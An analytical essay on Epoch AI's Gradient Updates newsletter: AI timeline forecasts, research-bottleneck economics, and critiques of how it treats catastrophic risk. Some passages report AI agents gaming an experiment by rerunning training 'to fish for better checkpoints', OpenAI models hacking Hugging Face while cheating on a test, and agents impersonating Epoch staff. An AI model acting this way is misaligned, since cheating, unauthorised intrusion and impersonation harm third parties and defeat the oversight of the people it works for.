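That possibility matters most for research on AI itself, where it leads to the software-only singularity. Erdil gave about a 10% chance that progress in algorithms would speed up tenfold for at least a few months at some point in the next decade while the stock of chips no more than doubled. He explained the low figure partly by arguing, as in his essay with Barnett, that a researcher's job takes more than reasoning and that research stalls without chips for experiments. He added that many important improvements in algorithms work only at large scale, so a lab that can't scale up may not find them or benefit from them.

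He called these arguments "not very strong". But he thought a singularity would be about 50% likely if they failed, so his 10% estimate implies roughly an 80% chance that they hold.

The argument about experiments depends on how well more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In the standard formula, research output is

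Y = (a·Cʳ + (1 − a)·Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

Here C is computing power and L is research labour, both relative to today's level, and a is computing power's share of spending. When σ is below 1, r is negative, and the labour term shrinks toward zero as L grows. Output then can't rise above a^(1/r), however many AI researchers there are.

In their March 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett used a σ of 0.7. With that value, if labour and computing power each take half of spending, even unlimited labour speeds up research only about fivefold, which fits their conclusion that a singularity would fizzle out before efficiency rose tenfold. But with a σ of 0.9 the limit is about 500-fold, and with a σ of 1 or more there is no limit.

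The 0.7 comes from a 2014 estimate by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval of how labour and capital substitute for each other in US manufacturing. Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate for AI research. As another sign that chips matter, they noted that AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental computing power and the fastest software progress of the fields they compared. They acknowledged that this evidence was poor and that AI research might be an exception. In a later Epoch essay on the intelligence explosion, Ho and Whitfill said the evidence in the whole debate was similarly poor and called for experiments to settle it.

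Another objection is that if everybody's brain ran 50 times slower, technology would surely advance much more slowly, so making researchers 50 times faster should speed it up a lot. Otherwise, research would have to be right at the edge of a bottleneck today, which would be a strange coincidence. This is a good argument against a hard limit, but the formula doesn't depend on one. With a σ of 0.7 and equal spending, slowing researchers down 50-fold cuts output to about a fifteenth, while speeding them up 50-fold raises it by a factor of 3.4. Rough balance isn't much of a coincidence either, since companies choose how much of each input to buy. However, the formula ignores that cleverer researchers might get the same knowledge from fewer experiments, in which case σ would not stay at 0.7.

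In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) use Amdahl's law to make the case for bottlenecks. This rule from computer science says that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole can go. If AI did 70% of the work a hundred times faster and the other 30% didn't change, the whole would go only about three times faster. They don't claim to know how much of AI research will resist automation, and they present their tests of AI agents as a way to find out.

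### What the newsletter says now

The newsletter's 2026 essays give some support to Erdil's view of how hard a researcher's job is. When Owen and Bye asked two agents to discover a new training technique, the agents struggled with more than coming up with ideas. Both padded their results by rerunning nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and one described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Newer models still couldn't match the human technique, even though they had probably seen it in their training data. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI R&D, though they add that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. They tested only one technique, so the result is weak evidence of how long the gap will last.

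The newsletter has moved away from Erdil's view on bottlenecks. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho called it "quite plausible" that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated all AI research. They said the bottlenecks don't clearly seem strong enough to prevent this.

They have doubts about the next step, from brilliant AIs to nanotechnology or fast spacecraft within a year or two. They argue that how quickly this could happen depends on how hard each technology is to build, which almost nobody has tried to work out. They suggest choosing one technology, stating how many AIs there are and what they can do, and estimating how long development would take. The only public example they could think of is Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size within weeks. They also cite Konstantin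 Tsiolkovsky, who calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did, though they admit they picked successes.

A related complaint led Denain, Kwon and Ho to write their list of research tasks for Epoch AI. They say forecasters extend whatever trend is easiest to measure, such as computing power or the length of coding tasks, and then guess what level of it would amount to an automated researcher. Erdil's use of Nvidia's revenue has the same weakness, although he at least derived his threshold from wages.

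Some outsiders have moved much further. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, thought until recently that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check. Erdil would presumably reply that in most work, answers aren't easy to check.

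### Erdil's own forecasts

Erdil has been moving in the same direction, though more slowly. Habryka's *AI Timelines* records a written debate from November 2023 between Erdil, Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs in 4 years, while Cotra said 13 and Erdil said 40. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together again.

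| Date | What Erdil was forecasting | Median | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years | 2063 |
| Spring 2025, podcast with Barnett | AI able to do any job that people could do remotely | 30 years | 2055 |
| April 2025, essay | Full automation of remote work | 20 years | 2045 |
| November 2026 | "Full automation" | 14 years | 2040 |

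These events differ slightly. If "full automation" in 2026 includes physical work, it is harder to reach than the automation of remote work, and Erdil's views have changed by more than the difference between the dates. His figure of 20 years was evidently rough, since the two figures from 2025 are a decade apart on nearly identical questions, and a chapter of his interview with Patel that year is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades".

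In the podcast, Barnett asked whether somebody who keeps revising in one direction should "update all the way". It's a fair challenge, because a forecaster who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to show a bias, but said he had been too pessimistic about AI's progress in mathematics and about revenue. In 2023 he thought a leading lab might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year in a decade, and by 2025 he expected that in 2028 or 2029. He has since revised in the same direction again.

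He is also more hopeful about the everyday abilities he had based his case on. In 2025 he and Barnett noted that Anthropic's Claude had taken about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game. In November 2026 he predicted that within a year AI would be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

Opinion at Epoch varied, and Barnett thought that he and Erdil were at the extremes. Asked when economic growth would exceed 5% for a couple of years running, Erdil said in around 35 years and Barnett said in 10 to 15. Even Barnett was more cautious than the head of Anthropic, so Epoch's range didn't include the shortest timelines in the industry.

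Some people thought Epoch was closed to those shorter timelines. In a LessWrong discussion started by aog, one participant wrote that Epoch's culture had felt like a "disgust reaction" to such claims instead of open curiosity. Someone the critic addressed as part of the team replied that they had moved toward shorter timelines a few years before, and asked for examples. The critic said the remark came from one conversation with Sevilla some years earlier, and acknowledged that Epoch was probably not like this in many other settings. A single remembered conversation is weak evidence about Epoch's culture and doesn't bear on the newsletter.

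It's also unclear how much the disagreement matters in practice. One forecaster, who put the chance of automating remote work within 10 years at 65–70%, against Erdil's 30%, thought people should act quite similarly under either estimate. Another reader disagreed, because 20 years would give politics much more influence over the outcome and make slow research programmes worth starting. The first forecaster thought the important disagreement was about the next three years. They gave a 25–30% chance of human-level AI in that period and suspected that Erdil's figure was very low.

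That gap has since narrowed a good deal. In November 2026 Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His 10% estimate in 2025 was for an event that had to happen on a fixed stock of chips. The newer estimate drops that condition, but it is for a more extreme outcome in a much shorter time. Kokotajlo put the chance of this outcome above 50%. According to Patel, the two agreed that the difference was not huge, and that either number was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

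## Did Epoch give catastrophic risk too little weight?

In early 2025 a critic asked on an online forum what good Epoch AI thought it was doing. Epoch researchers had recently talked at length on a podcast about AI replacing human workers within five to ten years, but the critic had heard no hint of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI leads to human extinction, loss of human control or harm on a similar scale. Epoch also built benchmarks that developers could aim for and informed investors about the bottlenecks to AI progress. The critic thought such work made disaster more likely as long as nobody knew how to make very capable AI safe. The critic also found it odd that two of Epoch's main donors, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, were known for wanting to reduce that risk.

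The complaint was about the podcast and the organisation, not any issue of Gradient Updates. However, Erdil, who wrote most of the newsletter at the time, was one of the podcast's speakers.

### Why Epoch kept quiet

Sevilla, Epoch's director, replied at length and noted that other managers might not endorse his views. He said he took the risks seriously and had helped start Epoch partly to get evidence about them. But he had become more sceptical over the previous two years, after seeing how society reacted to AI, taking part in several risk evaluations, and watching AI develop more gradually than he had expected.

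He said management had chosen not to discuss risk publicly, or to work publicly on measuring it, for three reasons. People at Epoch disagreed about risk, so they could not easily write from a consensus. The subject might alienate sceptical readers and partners. And the evidence was too weak for them to be comfortable writing about it. Epoch's aim was to improve debate and decision-making elsewhere by supplying reliable evidence, even if some projects, such as its FrontierMath benchmark, sped AI up a little.

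Some supporters had hoped that Epoch would first gain influence and then speak out about risk. Sevilla rejected that plan, though he said better evidence might lead Epoch to say more. He also pointed out that the podcast had touched on the subject near the end, when the speakers discussed how the share of the economy owned by humans might shrink, either peacefully or through an AI takeover.

These reasons apply better to Epoch's formal reports than to Gradient Updates. The newsletter's essays present only their authors' views, so they don't need a consensus. It has also covered other subjects on which the evidence is weak. Epoch AI describes it as open to "speculative forays", and in his timelines essay Erdil relied on a guess about how quickly Nvidia's growth would slow. The worry about alienating sceptics is the most awkward of the three for an organisation that promises not to tailor its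 findings to a narrative. Epoch can leave a subject out without misreporting it, and the policy may have helped it earn the trust of people who disagree about AI. But the policy also makes Epoch's silence poor evidence of what its researchers believe.

Most listeners couldn't have known that. A defender of Epoch thought the omission was harmless, because such a specialised podcast mostly reached people who already knew the arguments about risk, and repeating them every time would be preachy. Another participant agreed that not every episode needed a warning, but thought it would be strange never to give one, and that listeners would infer that these well-informed people weren't worried and that they needn't worry either. A third replied that many other well-informed people do worry in public, so a curious listener would notice the disagreement and look into it.

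The defence is weaker for the newsletter, because some of its essays reached readers of PC Gamer, who are less likely to know the arguments. But there is no obvious reason for an essay on a chatbot's electricity use to discuss extinction. The complaint is strongest against the two disputed essays, one on broad automation and one on long timelines, because both are about a world in which AI can do most people's jobs, and humans could lose control in such a world.

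### Mechanize and Epoch's formal answer

In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil left Epoch and announced Mechanize, a company that would build simulated workplaces where AI agents could learn to do jobs. Its aim was to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Barnett called the company a bet that AI's main value would come from broad automation rather than from "geniuses in a data center". He and Erdil had made the same argument a month earlier in a Gradient Updates essay, which now looked partly like a plan for the company.

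The authors' stake in an automation start-up is a reason to read their argument more carefully, but not to dismiss it. Anyone can check the growth accounting against public figures. Erdil had also forecast slow automation in 2023, so the founders' beliefs probably led them to start the company. Multi-decade timelines are, if anything, an awkward belief for the founder of an automation start-up. The authors' stake matters more where the essays rely on their own judgement, as in the labels they gave to medical scientists' tasks.

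Many people who worry about AI risk were angry because they had thought of Epoch as a safety organisation, and its staff were now going to speed AI up. Epoch had shared the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some took as an endorsement. One person asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations, since in early 2023 it had been raising money to last until September 2025 and its views might have changed since then. Others replied that Epoch had never claimed to be a safety organisation and that the founders, especially Barnett, had been open about their doubts. A later commenter noticed that Mechanize was concentrating on environments for reinforcement learning, which seem just as useful for building geniuses in a data centre.

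In June 2025 Epoch AI published Sevilla's formal answer, *What is Epoch?*. He wrote that Epoch will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, as long as their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It is not an AI development company, a policy think tank or a company incubator. It may point out what a policy would do, but won't recommend one. Staff with different beliefs are welcome until their goals diverge from Epoch's, and Epoch may negotiate a fair price with those who want to make money from work they did there. Sevilla also admitted that Epoch had made a mistake over FrontierMath by disclosing OpenAI's funding of the benchmark only to contributors who asked.

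The answer addresses the complaint about Mechanize better than the complaint about risk. It doesn't mention the decision to avoid the subject of risk, or the reasons Sevilla had given for it a few months earlier. Neutrality about policy doesn't explain that decision, because an organization can warn about a risk without recommending what to do about it.

One reader questioned the premise that people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. Three of Epoch's own staff, who knew far more than most, had just founded Mechanize, which the reader considered an incredibly bad decision. The objection assumes that Mechanize was a mistake, which its founders would deny. Still, people with the same data can draw opposite conclusions about what to do, as the founders of Mechanize and Apollo Research did.

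### Sevilla's views, and those of the Mechanize founders

Critics also looked to Sevilla's personal opinions to explain Epoch's silence. In Twitter posts, he gave a median of 2045 for the nearly full automation of society and a 15% chance that AI would turn out to be net bad for humans. He worried about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over economic and political roles, but was not very concerned about a violent AI takeover. On balance he supported faster development because he wanted his family and friends to benefit, and ten years might make a big difference for older relatives. He would not endanger them, or the current generation, for a small reduction in the chance of AI going extremely badly in the long term. He added that he should not make such a decision alone.

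One critic read this as a plain rejection of concern about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The critic argued that the risk could hardly be guiding Sevilla's work if he wouldn't give up anything else he valued to reduce it. Defenders replied that people can care about several things at once, and that someone can think the risk is important without giving up a lot to reduce it slightly. They also pointed to the 15%, and noted that many people count gradual disempowerment as an existential risk.

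The defenders read the quotation more accurately, but one of them went too far in treating the 15% as an estimate of existential risk. AI could leave people worse off than they would be without it but still alive and in charge. Sevilla gave no separate figure for extinction or permanent loss of control, so his estimate of those could be much lower. The posts also don't show what Epoch's other researchers think. When someone presented the posts as the company's culture, Sevilla objected that his views differed from those of his staff.

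The Mechanize founders are much more dismissive of the risk. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attacked a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who prominently argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argued that the book offers almost no empirical evidence and that its theory makes no testable predictions about today's AI systems. Mechanize published the essay seven months after they left Epoch, so it does not represent Epoch's views.

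It does suggest that the disputed newsletter essays left out catastrophic risk because their authors thought it small, not because they had forgotten it. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period when AI can do harm but can still be stopped, giving people time to notice dangerous behaviour and correct it. Their optimism depends on a fairly slow takeoff. Erdil and Barnett had argued for that premise in Gradient Updates, though the optimistic conclusion appeared elsewhere. The premise looks weaker now that Erdil himself sees a substantial chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029.

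### What the newsletter covers

None of this shows how the newsletter itself treats catastrophic risk. The table below covers fifteen issues. Five are those that Epoch AI lists as the most viewed of 2025, which the table classifies using Epoch AI's own summaries. The other ten are at the top of the newsletter's page on Epoch AI's website and run from May to August 2026. The table leaves out the later essays in Epoch AI's Substack archive, from September and October. Judging by their titles, those essays are about Huawei's chips, the falling price of AI, the number of AI agents and the automation of AI research, not catastrophic risk.

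| Issues | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|
| 2025: ChatGPT's energy use, DeepSeek's model design, reasoning models, an "AI Manhattan Project", broad automation | Absent from all five summaries |
| 2026: AI companies' revenue, benchmarks, financing, computing supply, Chinese job adverts, AI research tasks | Not the subject of any, judging by their titles |
| 2026: the cyber capabilities of Mythos | Covers serious cyberattacks, but not extinction or loss of control |
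| 2026: the hack of Hugging Face | Covers an attack by AI acting on its own, but only as a question of ability |
| 2026: the missing half of AI futurism debates | Names AI takeover as a question to study |
| 2026: control of capital after AGI | Mainly about ordinary people losing economic and political power |

One of the fifteen issues is mainly about a danger that might count as catastrophic, three more touch on such dangers, and some of the others may mention them in passing. The newsletter does seem to have paid more attention to danger in 2026, but the five popular essays are a small, unrepresentative sample of the 37 Epoch counted for 2025. The most surprising omission among those five is in the summary of the "AI Manhattan Project" essay, which estimates how large a training run a national race for very capable AI could produce but doesn't discuss whether such a race would be dangerous.

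In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Timothée Chauvin, Alexander Barry, Denain and Ho assessed Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release widely. They distinguished finding weaknesses in software from writing code that exploits them. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, mostly testing exploitation, the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

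The evidence on finding vulnerabilities was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 level, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to look for them. Mythos found just one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited piece of software. The four authors concluded that the danger was more than hype, and that if such models became widely available, people would have to fix software much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

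This careful work on a serious risk hardly fits a policy of not measuring risk in public. Sevilla had said Epoch might write more about danger when there was more evidence, and in cybersecurity it did. But the work examined what attackers could do with the model, not what the model might do by itself.

That second question came up six weeks later, when OpenAI reported that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The models had used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. In Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), Barry called the models' choice to do this "very important" but spent the rest of the essay on whether anyone should have been surprised that they could. He thought no one should have been, since the UK AI Security Institute had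 already found that the best models could take over a simulated company network, a task that would take human experts several working days. He ended by warning that more such attacks would follow if these abilities spread or if AIs took offensive action independently.

In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, a post on his own blog, Barry explained that he had asked only whether the hack needed a jump in ability, and he recommended other writers for other questions about the incident. Linch took up those questions in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, and wanted outside auditors to monitor companies' internal use of AI, mandatory logs for untested models, and reports of every incident on this scale.

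A single essay can reasonably leave that to others. Still, a catastrophe in which humans lose control would require an AI that is able to cause great harm and chooses to, and both of the newsletter's cyber essays covered only the ability. Epoch has some direct experience with what AIs choose to do. In November 2026 it reported that AI agents in an outside group's alignment test had probed its website and impersonated its staff, though they accessed no private data. Epoch published this as a formal report, not a newsletter essay.

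Denain and Ho came closest to the classic worry about AI in their July 2026 essay on AI futurism for Epoch AI, where they asked whether AIs could develop bioweapons or nanotechnology to take over the world. They listed this among questions that "matter a ton for human welfare" and that can't be answered by looking at GDP growth, but they didn't try to answer it.

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) dealt with a slower danger at much greater length. AGI here means AI and robots that can do essentially all human work. If nobody needs workers, most income will go to whoever owns the machines. Governments might share it out by paying everyone a basic income, holding shares in a public fund, or giving citizens shares of their own. At the extreme, each citizen could have a device that shuts down some of the machines.

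Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy spread after the Industrial Revolution partly because the powerful needed workers, who could strike. Citizens living on a basic income would have no such leverage if the state stopped paying, but a kill switch would give them some. Trammell and Ho also give the opposing argument, that rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. They don't say which side is right, but they warn that the range of politically feasible options may start to shrink.

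This is essentially gradual disempowerment, though the essay doesn't use the term, and it is close to Sevilla's earlier worry about how humans would keep their wealth. In the essay, people lose power to the owners of obedient machines, whereas the usual fear is that humans will lose control of the machines themselves. If an AI disobeyed everyone, the choice between a basic income and a public fund would be largely irrelevant.

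On this evidence, the 2025 criticism was fair to the newsletter's best-known essays but is only partly fair now. In 2026, Gradient Updates published serious work on cyberattacks and the loss of economic power, but still little on why an AI might act against people's wishes or how anyone would stop it.

### Who still funds Epoch

Donors concerned about AI risk still fund Epoch. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving granted it $22.7 million for general support in October 2026, nearly half of the roughly $48 million it has given since 2022. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is also concerned with AI risk, added $451,000 that month. Coefficient Giving had also granted $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, but it may have decided on that grant before hearing about the launch. The 2026 grant is better evidence of continued support, because Coefficient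 Giving had eighteen months to consider the complaints before making it.

It suggests that Epoch's largest donor did not feel misled, or not badly enough to stop funding it. It doesn't show that the donor approves of how the newsletter treats risk. Sevilla thought the donor funded Epoch mainly for evidence to use in its own models of AI, and said he had turned down topics the donor's staff suggested. The endorsement is not fully independent, since Epoch's board in January 2026 included Ajeya Cotra, who had worked for the donor.

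A smaller donor, a grantmaker worried about misuse and misalignment, did praise the newsletter on Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI*, a fundraising page from soon after the newsletter began. The grantmaker, who gave only a token amount, described finding what looked like an error in Epoch's work. Epoch then published an issue explaining its method, which the grantmaker found convincing. The grantmaker had also considered whether Epoch's work might encourage a race to build AI, and guessed that the effect was small because most people already knew AI was a big deal and the leading companies knew far more than Epoch could tell them.

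Epoch AI also has a financial interest in the AI industry's success. It lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, all companies it studies, and invests part of its own funds in AI and chip stocks. It says it considers editorial independence when choosing partners, and none of the critics cited here showed that this money had influenced an essay. But readers should know about this interest when Epoch's authors leave out AI's dangers.
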